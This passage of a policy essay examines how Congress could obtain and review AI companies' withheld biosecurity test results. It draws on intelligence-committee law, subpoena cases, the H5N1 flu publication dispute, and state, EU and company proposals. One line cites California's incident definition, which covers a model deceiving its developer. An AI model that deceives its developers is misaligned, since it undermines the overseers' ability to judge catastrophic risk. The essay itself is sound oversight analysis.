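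The scheme came about partly because the journal's peer reviewers asked for sensitive details that the authors had left out. The published paper contains much more information than the December 2024 preprint. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said that scientists she spoke to found the work more convincing than earlier papers on AI and biosecurity because it included data. AI companies that withhold their evidence lose some of this persuasiveness.

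IBBIS is not fully independent of the study, because Alexanian co-wrote the paper and Microsoft's endowment pays for the access scheme. A scientist who suspects that the study is wrong and wants the withheld data must therefore apply to an organisation that helped produce it. The promise to give reasons for a refusal is some protection, but applicants have no outside body to appeal to unless IBBIS creates one. The same problem will arise if developers themselves restrict access to some biological AI tools, as Carter proposes in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*.

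### The most cautious reviewer

James Diggans of the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, another of the paper's authors, described its review at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Reviewers' opinions varied widely and tended to follow their personal tolerance for risk. He said the most risk-averse reviewers can have outsized influence, because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied.

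Adding reviewers makes unanimous approval less likely. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a passage, it has a 90% chance of getting past one reviewer but only about a 15% chance (0.9 to the power of 18) of getting past 18. Real reviewers talk to one another and share information, so their objections are not independent, but each added reviewer still lowers the chance of unanimity. Had the flu board needed unanimity in March 2012, the six dissenters would have blocked Fouchier's paper. A majority vote limits the power of the most cautious members, but the board may then ignore the one person who has spotted a real danger.

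Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models of proteins, told the workshop that his company asked outside expert reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks rather than hypothetical ones, and that they reached agreement fairly easily. Clear instructions probably help reviewers agree, but they also give the company some control over the answer, since reviewers are less likely to object to a danger they have been told to set aside.

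Diggans pointed out that nobody can settle these arguments by making the proteins and testing whether they work as weapons. A second team can repeat the computer analysis and check how often the screening fails, but it cannot safely measure how much harm would follow. Reviewers still have to judge that harm themselves, and it is what they are most likely to disagree about.

### RAND's disclosure framework

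Research institutions now have less outside help with such decisions. Snyder and colleagues argue that the flu board has not offered this kind of advice since the H5N1 controversy (cited in Atanda, Nicotra, Sperisen and colleagues, 2025, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*). The framework was written for the Meselson Center, which works on biological threats at the research organisation RAND, and is designed to cover subjects such as AI in biology that government rules on dangerous pathogens may miss.

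The framework has 26 questions in two forms. The lead researcher completes the first form before the project is approved. Its ten questions cover what hazardous information the work might produce, who could misuse it, how bad the harm could be, and what benefits people would lose if the centre restricted it. A researcher who expects no hazard can skip most of the questions about risk. The second form has 16 questions and is due within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the project's midpoint, when the researcher should know more about what the project will find. The team completes both again at the end, before publication, in case the project has found something unexpected.

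Some answers on the second form become scores from one to five for likelihood and consequence. The likelihood scale comes from a directive that tells US intelligence analysts how to express probabilities. The team averages the scores, adjusts them, and finds the risk level on a five-by-five grid. There are four possible outcomes:

- publish everything
- publish the results without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data
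- share the results only with selected people who need to know
- do not do the research

For example, a project that scores three for likelihood and two for consequence would normally publish its results without the methods.

The grid works badly for unlikely catastrophes, as Atanda and colleagues acknowledge. It can put a 0.01% chance of disaster in the same box as a 1% chance, although the expected harm from the second is a hundred times greater. They recommend extra care with these cases and treat the grid as one consideration among several. Its main value may be that it gets people to write down their reasons while they can still change the project. NIH did not recognise the danger of the flu experiments it had funded until the researchers submitted their papers.

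The centre's leadership makes the final decision. For a novel, severe or difficult case, it can convene a review board of internal and external experts, but that board only advises. The framework encourages institutions to consider publishing anonymised case summaries or statistics, so outsiders might learn how often a centre withholds results, but they would find it harder to learn whether it overruled its advisers. Atanda and colleagues also report that a member of their expert panel warned that once the government has hazardous information, even on a need-to-know basis, its spread is very difficult to control. That warning is relevant to any plan to involve Congress.

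### Who the reviewers were and what they could say

In all three cases, the organisation that did or funded the research had a large say in choosing the reviewers, whereas the CIA does not choose or pay the senators who oversee it. The Microsoft team arranged its own consultation, and RAND's leaders decide when to convene their board. NIH paid for the flu experiments, managed the board that reviewed them, and funded some of its members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, said the possible effect on his funding had crossed his mind, though he voted for publication because he thought it was right. Anthony Fauci, whose institute within NIH funded the work, called the idea of revenge "preposterous". He may well have been right, but a reviewer who depends on a funder can feel pressure without any threat.

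The flu board saw the complete manuscripts, which is more than most outsiders see of a withheld AI finding. But some people misunderstood how lethal the viruses were until they heard from the authors, so reviewers need to be able to ask questions as well as read documents. Reviewers also need time. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he could not properly assess some new data that the board first saw at the March meeting and that nobody had peer reviewed.

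The public never saw some of the evidence behind the March vote. NIH said that the board had considered "highly pertinent but as yet unpublished epidemiologic data" as well as security information. Other scientists could judge the manuscripts once the journals published them, but they had to trust the board about the other evidence.

Board members could disagree in public about the science, and the official report includes the minority's reasons. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, criticised how NIH had run the review in a letter to the agency, which he did not release but someone leaked to *Science* and *Nature*. He wrote that the agenda and speakers at the March meeting favoured publication, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. NIH's Amy Patterson rejected the charge and said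 that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). A congressman then asked NIH and the White House how they had reached their decisions.

The leak also showed how a dissent can spread hazardous information. In the letter, Osterholm mentioned that Fouchier had told the closed meeting about a further, more dangerous result, so anyone who read it learned that the result existed. A right to publish dissent would therefore need some check on technical content, by someone who could not use it to suppress the criticism.

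Knowledge of virology seems to have mattered more than security vetting. The main disagreement was over how lethal Fouchier's virus was, and a clearance does not help anyone interpret animal experiments. Security specialists can say more about who might try to use the paper and what they could do with it. The classified briefing may have influenced some votes, but the board's published reasons are mostly about the virus, disease monitoring and international cooperation. The board did not say how much weight it gave to each.

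The people who understood the science best often had a stake in the decision. Flu researchers dominated the WHO meeting that called for full publication, and restrictions would have made their own work harder. Osterholm argued in Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* (2012) that such reviews need "disinterested experts from a variety of fields". During the week of the March meeting, the government issued a new policy requiring agencies to identify and monitor the dangerous research they fund. Keim complained that the policy still did not require disinterested people to review that research.

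## What Congress can demand from a spy agency and from an AI company

The flu papers reached a government board because the government had paid for the experiments. It has no such leverage over tests that a company pays for itself. Congress can still force a private company to hand over its records, and the courts are more willing to help it do so than they would be against the CIA, so a copy of the intelligence committees would not fail simply because AI developers are private. The main gap is that no company has to tell Congress when it finds something hazardous.

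### The duty to inform

Three consecutive sections of Title 50 set out what the executive branch must tell the congressional intelligence committees. Section 3091 requires the President to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not started yet. Section 3092 puts a similar duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies, who must also give either committee any material on intelligence activities that it requests for its work. Section 3093 covers covert action, meaning operations to influence events abroad without revealing the American role. The President must approve each operation in a written finding and report it to the committees.

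A senator on the committee can therefore learn about a programme without first suspecting that it exists, because officials have to raise it themselves. However, section 3092 applies only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, while section 3091 rules out secrecy as a reason for withholding. Officials and senators who disagree about whether to disclose a detail can therefore each cite a section in their favour.

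In extraordinary circumstances, the President can report a covert action to only eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The President must give written reasons for limiting the report and, within 180 days, either give all members of both committees access to the finding or explain in writing why not. PolicyRisk's *Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, an online summary of the law, describes these briefings as oral, with no documents and no staff in the room.

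After one such briefing in 2003, on National Security Agency surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter and put a copy in a safe. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without consulting people who were. A legislator briefed on an uplift trial on the same terms would have the same trouble, since few members of Congress can tell whether a laboratory step is a serious obstacle.

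The duty also depends heavily on the people who owe it. PolicyRisk points out that the executive branch decides what counts as a significant anticipated activity, that a committee cannot ask about a programme it has never heard of, and that no court has ever enforced the requirement. The Senate committee's study of the CIA's interrogation programme, approved by nine votes to six in 2012, also found that the agency had given its overseers inaccurate information. Still, an official who conceals a programme from the committees is breaking the law, which gives the committees grounds for complaint when they find out.

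### Subpoenas and contempt

Congress's main tool against private parties is the subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The Constitution doesn't mention it, but the Supreme Court upheld the Senate's power to use it in the leading case, *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). A Senate committee investigating a former attorney general, Harry Daugherty, had subpoenaed his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. Mally refused to come, and the Senate had him arrested. The Court reasoned that a legislature cannot make sensible laws without information and that the people who have it will often not volunteer it.

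A congressional inquiry must have a legislative purpose, meaning it must concern something Congress could pass a law about. Congress may not use a subpoena to put someone on trial or to expose private affairs for the sake of exposure. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a union organiser who had refused to tell a House committee which of his former associates had been Communists. The committee had never made clear what it was investigating, so he could not tell whether its questions were relevant.

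An inquiry into AI and biological weapons would easily pass this test, because members of Congress are already drafting bills on the testing and release of AI models and would clearly have a use for the test results. The committee would also need authority over the subject under its chamber's rules, which is more a practical difficulty than a constitutional one. Halchin and Kaiser cite a 2010 report in which a commission on weapons of mass destruction complained that the committee structure did not suit threats that fall under several committees. A finding about AI and biology might interest the committees for commerce, health, homeland security and intelligence, and each could leave it to the others.

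If someone ignores a congressional subpoena, the House or Senate can send its own officers to arrest them, as the Senate did with Mally Daugherty, but neither chamber has used this power since the 1930s. Either chamber can also refer the person for prosecution. Refusal is a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison, although in practice the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case.

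The Senate has another option under a 1978 law, now section 1365 of Title 28. It can ask the federal district court in Washington to order compliance with a subpoena, and a judge can penalise anyone who disobeys the order until they comply. The Senate's own lawyers bring the case, so it does not need the Justice Department. The law covers any natural person, so a committee can address its subpoena to a company's chief executive. The House has no such law and has sued under the courts' general powers instead. Its subpoenas lapse every two years when a new Congress begins.

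Section 1365 does not apply to executive branch officials acting in their official capacity, unless the official is relying on a personal objection, such as the right against self-incrimination. If the CIA director refused a subpoena on the President's instructions, the Senate could not use this law. It would have to apply pressure in some other way, such as cutting the agency's budget or holding up nominations. The head of an AI company who refused the same subpoena would not be exempt, so Congress is in a stronger position in court against the company than against the agency.

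### The Backpage case

The best recent example involves Backpage.com, a classified advertising website. In 2015 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, under Republican Rob Portman and Democrat Claire McCaskill, was investigating online sex trafficking. Backpage said publicly that it led its industry in screening out advertisements for trafficked children, and the senators wanted to know how the screening worked.

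The subcommittee first approached Backpage in April 2015 and issued a subpoena in July. Backpage objected that the subpoena was too broad. On 1 October the subcommittee replaced it with a narrower one to the chief executive, Carl Ferrer, who argued that the First Amendment protected decisions about which advertisements to publish. The subcommittee overruled him in November and ordered him to comply. He handed over some documents but withheld others on how the company reviewed advertisements. He also failed to appear at a hearing that month.

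On 17 March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue to enforce the subpoena, its first such suit in more than twenty years. Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled for the subcommittee on 5 August. She found that trafficking was a proper subject for legislation, that the documents were relevant to it, and that Ferrer had not shown how producing them would violate the First Amendment. Ferrer asked the higher courts to suspend her order, and on 13 September the Supreme Court refused.

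The subcommittee eventually received more than a million pages. It concluded in its January 2017 report that Backpage had been deleting words that suggested an advertisement was for a child and then publishing the rest of the advertisement. The internal documents proved that the company's public account of its safety work had been badly misleading. Ferrer and other executives attended a hearing that month but invoked their right against self-incrimination. In May 2017 an appeals court vacated Collyer's orders, holding that the dispute was over because the subcommittee had finished its investigation. The senators already had the documents, but her reasoning is weak as precedent because the orders were vacated.

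The Backpage case shows that a private company cannot simply refuse a Senate subpoena. The company had money, good lawyers and a constitutional argument that judges took seriously, and it still lost. But fourteen months passed between the first subpoena and the Supreme Court's refusal to intervene, which would be a long wait for evidence about an AI model already in use. Most companies would probably settle sooner, since few want a unanimous Senate against them, but one that expected the evidence to be embarrassing would have a reason to hold out.

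The senators also had plenty of outside evidence that something was wrong, which an AI company's unpublished biology trial does not produce. Anyone could read the advertisements, police had made arrests because of them, and the main American charity for missing children had found that Backpage featured in most of the public's reports of suspected child trafficking.

### What a company could object to

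Companies often describe their test methods and custom-built benchmarks as trade secrets. A trade-secret claim may persuade a committee to handle documents carefully, but it does not entitle the company to withhold them. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), Ashland had given the Federal Trade Commission confidential estimates of its natural gas reserves, and a House subcommittee asked the commission for them. Ashland sued to stop the handover, arguing that the estimates were trade secrets. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to stop it, because judges presume that a committee will treat such material responsibly. The case also shows that Congress can get a company's evidence from a regulator that already has it.

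A company cannot claim executive privilege, the President's right to keep some official communications confidential, because the privilege belongs to the executive branch. But the privilege could still become an obstacle for Congress if a company tested its model together with a government agency. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed the telephone company AT&T for FBI letters requesting warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it, arguing that release would damage national security. The appeals court at first declined to rule for either side and told the department and the subcommittee to negotiate, and they eventually reached an agreement. An AI company that held the results of a joint test with the government might likewise be willing to give them to Congress but face a government lawsuit to stop it.

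The most important objection to handing over withheld findings is that they are too dangerous to share, but American law recognises no privilege for information hazards. A company could tell the committee that every extra copy increases the risk, and a sensible committee might agree to read the material at the company's offices or to leave out the steps it did not need. The committee would not have to agree to either. Separate rules govern what it could then release to the public.

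### Knowing what to ask for

Congress can therefore compel AI developers to hand over documents, but developers have no routine duty to report to Congress, so a committee must already know roughly what it wants before it can demand it. A subpoena has to describe the documents it covers. A committee could ask for "all tests of biological capability since January", but it would have to think of asking, choose the right companies, and repeat the request as new results came in. The intelligence committees are supposed to be told about new programmes without making such requests.

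The gap between oversight of spy agencies and of AI companies is widest when a company never mentions an alarming result. If a company announces a conclusion but withholds the evidence, a committee knows what to subpoena, but it can learn about an unannounced result only from an employee, a rival, an outside tester or a lucky question. Whistleblower protection therefore matters more in this field than in one where regulators receive regular reports.

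Companies briefly had something closer to a standing duty to report to the executive branch. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act requiring companies training the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department, including tests of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to develop. The reports did not go to Congress, but a committee could have asked the department for them, much as the House subcommittee did in the *Ashland* case. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

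Nothing in the Constitution prevents Congress from creating such a duty. Before drug companies can sell a new drug, they have to give the Food and Drug Administration full reports of their clinical trials, including material they regard as commercially confidential. Congress's access to an intelligence agency differs from its access to an AI company because of the statutes it has passed so far, and it could change them.

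### What the states have added

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, now regulate the developers of the most powerful models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, groups the state laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The laws all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares them with the European Union's code of practice and a proposal from Anthropic.

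| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who has a routine right to see unredacted biological evidence |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nobody outside the company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nobody outside the company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits begin in January 2028 | An auditor the company hires, as far as the audit requires |
| EU code of practice | In use since August 2025, for companies that sign | The European Commission's AI Office |
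| Anthropic's federal proposal | Not law | An independent evaluator |

California's law came first, in September 2025. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, for example. The definition excludes information that people can get in similar form elsewhere, which is close to the first principle in *Propaganda or Science*. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025).

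The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use of its models. The office can pass incident reports to the legislature and the federal government, but the state's records law exempts them from public disclosure. The law limits incidents to cases such as harm that has already happened, stolen model weights that lead to injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk, so a trial in which a model helps beginners past a difficult laboratory step does not count. Such a trial may also have no bearing on internal use, in which case the state might hear about it only through the published summary.

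A developer can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In the published version, it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law gives no state official a right to read the originals, but these rules would help anyone with a subpoena by ensuring that the evidence still exists when a committee asks for it. The descriptions would also help a committee decide what to request. For example, if a company noted that it had removed two pages on virus growth for public safety, the committee could ask for those pages. The rules do less about information that a company leaves out of a summary, because leaving it out doesn't count as a redaction.

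A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An attorney general who suspected a violation would probably want the original test results and could try to get them through an ordinary investigation. As with Congress, someone would first need a reason to be suspicious.

New York came close to giving state officials access to AI companies' unredacted safety protocols. The RAISE bill as first introduced would have let the attorney general read them on request, according to New York State Senate records. A later draft in the same records extended access to state security officials and allowed only redactions that federal law required. It also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to hire an outside auditor every year. For a biology finding,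 these test records would have been more useful than the protocol, which describes how a company plans to test.

Legislators dropped the audit from New York's RAISE Act before the bill passed. The attorney general's access was removed during negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, who had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

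The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's rules on redaction. Developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Each year the office must send a summary of incidents to the leaders of both parties in the state legislature, which preserves some of the intelligence committees' bipartisanship, but the summary will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. The office can also consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might use this power to ask for unredacted test results, though a company could argue that the legislature had considered and removed that access.

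The Illinois General Assembly restored the audit in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the law. The company can insist that the auditor read the material on site and take no notes, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

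This is the first American law to give an outsider a right to see such evidence, but the audit covers only compliance with the section on safety frameworks and related reports. If a company has promised to run an uplift trial before each release, the auditor can check that the trial took place and that the company followed its own rules about the result. The auditor could certify compliance without determining whether the trial tested the right laboratory step. Answering that scientific question would take some knowledge of virology, while the law requires experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models.

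The company then redacts the auditor's report before the state receives it, and officials who ask for access also get a redacted version. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. Yet the Act exempts unredacted audit reports the state holds from public records requests. Its drafters evidently expected that officials might have some, perhaps because a company had handed one over voluntarily or during an investigation.

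Illinois also forbids companies from punishing employees who manage these risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities. California has similar protections. New York's legislators removed such protections from their bill, and its sponsor argued that existing labour law already covered most of the same conduct. An employee who knows about an unpublished trial can tell officials that it exists, which a committee would need to know to draft a subpoena.

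### Europe's code and the federal proposals

The European Union gives officials more access to the evidence itself than any American state does. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, while Meta refused. Every signatory must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others.

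A company that signs must give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a detailed report on each covered model by the time the model goes on sale. The company may redact it only where national security law requires. The report includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the relevant tests, and the office can ask for more. These samples could be the transcripts that companies consider too hazardous to publish. The public gets at most a summary without sensitive details.

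The code shows that a government can require unredacted evidence from private companies without publishing it. But the code does little for Congress, because the AI Office has no obligation to American legislators, and European confidentiality rules restrict what the office can pass on. If the US government classified a biology finding from a joint test, American law could also forbid the company from sending it to the AI Office.

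A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license private organisations to audit large AI developers, according to DLA Piper. The draft, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would also override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senate negotiators have been working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Officials would find it hard to justify blocking a model without seeing its test results, so such a law could bring unredacted evidence into a federal agency. A congressional committee could then request that evidence from the agency.

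OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require companies to submit their models for government evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not stop a release. In a provision-by-provision critique in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that the company would both write the safety report and decide what to redact from it. The blueprint's annual audit would not solve this, because the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests that companies file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator and that someone be responsible for settling disputes over redactions.

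Khan also warns about the order in which Congress acts. An override of state laws would take effect at once, while federal testing methods and auditors would take years to develop. If Congress overrode state laws without developing federal testing and auditing, developers could no longer even be required to explain their redactions and keep the originals, leaving a future committee with less to subpoena.

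Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes requiring developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering biological weapons among other dangers. It also proposes that they hire an independent evaluator, who would read the unredacted versions of the latest report and of the system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. The evaluator could also use the company's most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would then publish a review saying whether the redactions were appropriate, whether they removed anything important, and whether the evaluator disagreed with the company's main conclusions.

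This is much closer to an attestation than the Illinois audit is, since the evaluator would judge the risk as well as the company's compliance. A federal agency could act if the evaluator lacked enough time or access. In the version Anthropic describes, the remedies could include fines and a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the problem. The company would still choose its evaluator, at least at first. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might look for a lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases. Anthropic also says that, ideally, a government agency would be able to do the evaluator's job itself.

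The proposal gives Congress no access of its own. The agency would receive incident reports and could ask for details of the company's security, but its general review would rely on system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reports. A committee that wanted the underlying biology would have to subpoena the company, though it could use an evaluator's public judgement on the redactions to decide where to look. To give a committee what the intelligence committees have, Congress would need to add duties to notify the committee when a test crosses a set danger threshold and to provide the unredacted results on request. Section 1365 already lets the Senate go to court if a company's chief executive refuses its subpoena for those results.

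## Clearance and the right to publish

A committee that obtains a company's unredacted test results must decide who may read them and how much to tell the public. The clearance system largely determines who can read intelligence documents, but it is of little use for a company's biology findings. A clearance gives nobody a right to see those findings, and it doesn't bring the penalties that deter people from leaking government secrets. Congress's rules on publication are easier to apply to these findings. A committee would face fewer obstacles to publishing a company's secret than one of the CIA's, which is worrying when the secret is a laboratory method.

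### What a clearance does

Agencies do not vet members of Congress, the President or federal judges before showing them secrets, according to ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023). What each member of Congress sees depends largely on committee assignments, which party leaders control. Representatives swear an oath of secrecy once in each Congress, but senators take none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (updated May 2026).

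Congressional staff generally need a clearance that matches the document's level, which is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret depending on how much damage its release could do. They must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. A representative may have two cleared personal aides, neither of whom can see the most tightly controlled intelligence. A senator may have two, or three if the senator sits on certain committees, such as Armed Services. A legislator who wanted help with a classified document on virology might therefore have no cleared aide who could provide it.

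Committees are better placed because both chambers' clearance rules cover consultants, so a committee could hire a virologist and sponsor a clearance. But the background investigation can take months, and clearances normally go only to US citizens. Ron Fouchier would not ordinarily have qualified because he is Dutch, though he knew more about his flu virus than almost anyone.

Because members of Congress are exempt from vetting, they cannot formally challenge a decision to classify information. Obama's classification order gives that right to authorised holders of the information. *Senator's Challenge to War Powers Secrecy Blocked*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the order defines an authorised holder as someone whom an agency has vetted and found eligible. Senator Chris Murphy therefore could not use the procedure to challenge the secrecy of a report to Congress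 on the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, although he had the report lawfully and had some reason to think a challenge would work.

People who leak classified information can lose their jobs and go to prison. Prosecutors usually rely on the Espionage Act of 1917, which covers information relating to the national defence and carries up to ten years in prison for each offence. The Act is older than the modern classification system, and its main provisions do not mention classification. But courts have generally expected prosecutors to show that the government was keeping the information closely held, and a classification marking is good evidence that it was.

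### A cleared reviewer at a private company

A Top Secret clearance gives a virologist no special right to see the results of an AI company's uplift trial. The company can refuse to share them and, because most such findings are unclassified, can show them to one of the virologist's colleagues who has no clearance.

If the virologist then posted the transcripts online, the company could sue for breach of a nondisclosure agreement. The leak might also count as theft of a trade secret under federal law, but that law protects the transcripts for their commercial value and requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner. A federal law closer to the danger makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to teach others to make a weapon of mass destruction. It applies only if the person intends the information to help someone commit a violent crime or knows that the recipient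 plans to use it for one. A reviewer who leaked through carelessness, or to warn the public, would have no such intent.

Some vetting of reviewers would still be sensible. A clearance investigation looks for debts, foreign ties and past conduct that might lead someone to betray a secret. It reveals little about whether a person understands ferret experiments or would profit from a particular answer. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which controls access to the withheld data on protein design, checks applicants' affiliations and intended use, which is closer to the vetting that reviewers of a biology finding need.

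Clearance would matter if the reviewer had to compare a company's results with secret intelligence about who is trying to make biological weapons. The flu board received a classified briefing of this kind in 2012. A review body might therefore want a few cleared members, but it would have no reason to stop people without clearance from reviewing the biology.

### Protecting private information without classifying it

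Federal agencies have long marked some documents as sensitive without classifying them. The Congressional Research Service's *“Sensitive But Unclassified” Information and Other Controls* (2006) found that no statute defined the term and that agencies used it inconsistently. The label alone did not exempt a document from the Freedom of Information Act. When Congress wanted stronger protection for hazardous information held privately, it passed laws for particular industries.

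The strongest of these laws covers nuclear plants. Since 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses them, has had the power to stop people from disclosing *Safeguards Information*, the details of how a plant is protected against theft and sabotage. The plant's owner writes the security plan, which is not classified. To read it, a person must need it for their work and pass a background check, which usually includes fingerprinting and a search of FBI criminal records. The rules bind anyone who has the information, whether or not they work for a plant, and violators can be fined or prosecuted. The statute states that it does not authorise withholding anything from the responsible committees of Congress.

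High-risk chemical plants later came under a similar scheme. Their owners sent the Department of Homeland Security assessments of how terrorists might attack the plants. The department protected these as *chemical-terrorism vulnerability information*, and readers needed training and a reason to see them. In July 2023 Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse, and the department lost its power to make plants comply. A scheme for AI findings that depended on periodic renewal could lapse in the same way while companies and reviewers still held hazardous documents.

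The scheme closest to biology covers *select agents*, the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. Laboratories must register before working with them. A 2002 law bars federal agencies from releasing records that show which laboratory holds which pathogen in response to freedom-of-information requests, though Congress can still see them. The law is meant to stop thieves from finding the pathogens. It does not limit what a laboratory publishes about its experiments, so it would not have restricted the flu papers.

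Chemical accident scenarios get the most open treatment. Plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals must tell the Environmental Protection Agency how far a worst-case release could spread and how many people live within that distance. The agency planned to put the scenarios online, but the FBI and others warned that terrorists could search them for the deadliest target. Congress passed a law in 1999, and the rules that followed let anyone who shows identification at a federal reading room read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month and take notes, but not make copies.

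Safeguards Information is the closest fit for a withheld biology finding. Its rules cover material that a private company creates, require readers to be vetted but not to hold a clearance, and penalize careless or deliberate disclosure by anyone. They also preserve congressional access, so a company could not use them to keep evidence from a committee.

Nuclear plant security rules are a far from perfect model for hazardous AI biosecurity findings. A nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, so the regulator routinely sees its security plan, but no federal agency licenses AI developers. A plant can also change its locks and guard rotas after a leak, whereas nobody can change how a virus grows. A law forbidding everyone to repeat a scientific result would run into the free-speech problem that the courts never resolved in the *Progressive* case. A narrower law could bind only those who received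 the finding through an official review, leaving scientists free to publish their own discoveries.

Reading rooms would be a bad place for a laboratory method, because a reader could remember it. Limiting readers to ten plants a month works because the danger lies in comparing thousands of sites. But a reading room could hold less hazardous material that companies leave out of their reports, such as a trial's full statistical results or its criteria for success. A sceptical statistician could check the analysis there without applying to the company for access.

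### How Congress can publish a secret

Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate intelligence committee, sets out how the committee can release information. Any member can request a vote, and the committee must hold it within five days. A majority has to find that disclosure would serve the public interest. If the information is classified and came from the executive branch, and the executive wants it kept secret, the committee must then consult the Senate's majority and minority leaders and notify the President.

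The President has five days to object in writing and explain why national security outweighs the public interest. The full Senate can then consider the matter in closed session. It may release some or all of the information, keep it secret, or leave the final decision to the committee, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

The House committee follows similar steps, including the five days for the President to object. If the President objects, the committee can vote to refer the matter to the full House with a recommendation. It can present the material in a secret session of the House to help decide whether to publish it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate*. If the House does not approve the recommendation, the matter goes back to the committee for further review.

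Neither chamber appears ever to have used these steps to publish something over a President's objection. The Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that the Senate committee had not invoked section 8 in nearly forty years, although some members said they had wanted to warn the public that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' telephone records. Point of Order (2014), a blog on congressional law, attributed this partly to the elaborate procedure. Threats to use section 8 may have had some effect. Common Dreams (2014) reported that senators talked of invoking it in 2014 because the CIA and other agencies kept delaying the committee's report on interrogation. The committee published a summary of the report that December, after long negotiations over redactions.

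The House committee used its rule in January 2018, when its Republican majority voted to release a memorandum accusing the FBI of misleading a court to get a surveillance warrant on a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. President Trump approved the release within days. The committee then voted unanimously to publish the Democrats' reply, but Trump objected, and it came out about two weeks later with redactions. Readers had two rival accounts of evidence they could not see. A committee divided in this way could also publish only the parts of a biology trial that suited the majority's view of AI regulation.

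Congress can also order a release by passing a law, which carries more weight than a committee vote, though officials still choose the redactions. In 2023 it voted without opposition to require the Director of National Intelligence to declassify information on possible links between a Wuhan laboratory and the origin of COVID-19. The director produced a short report that summer, and some senators complained that it omitted details the law required.

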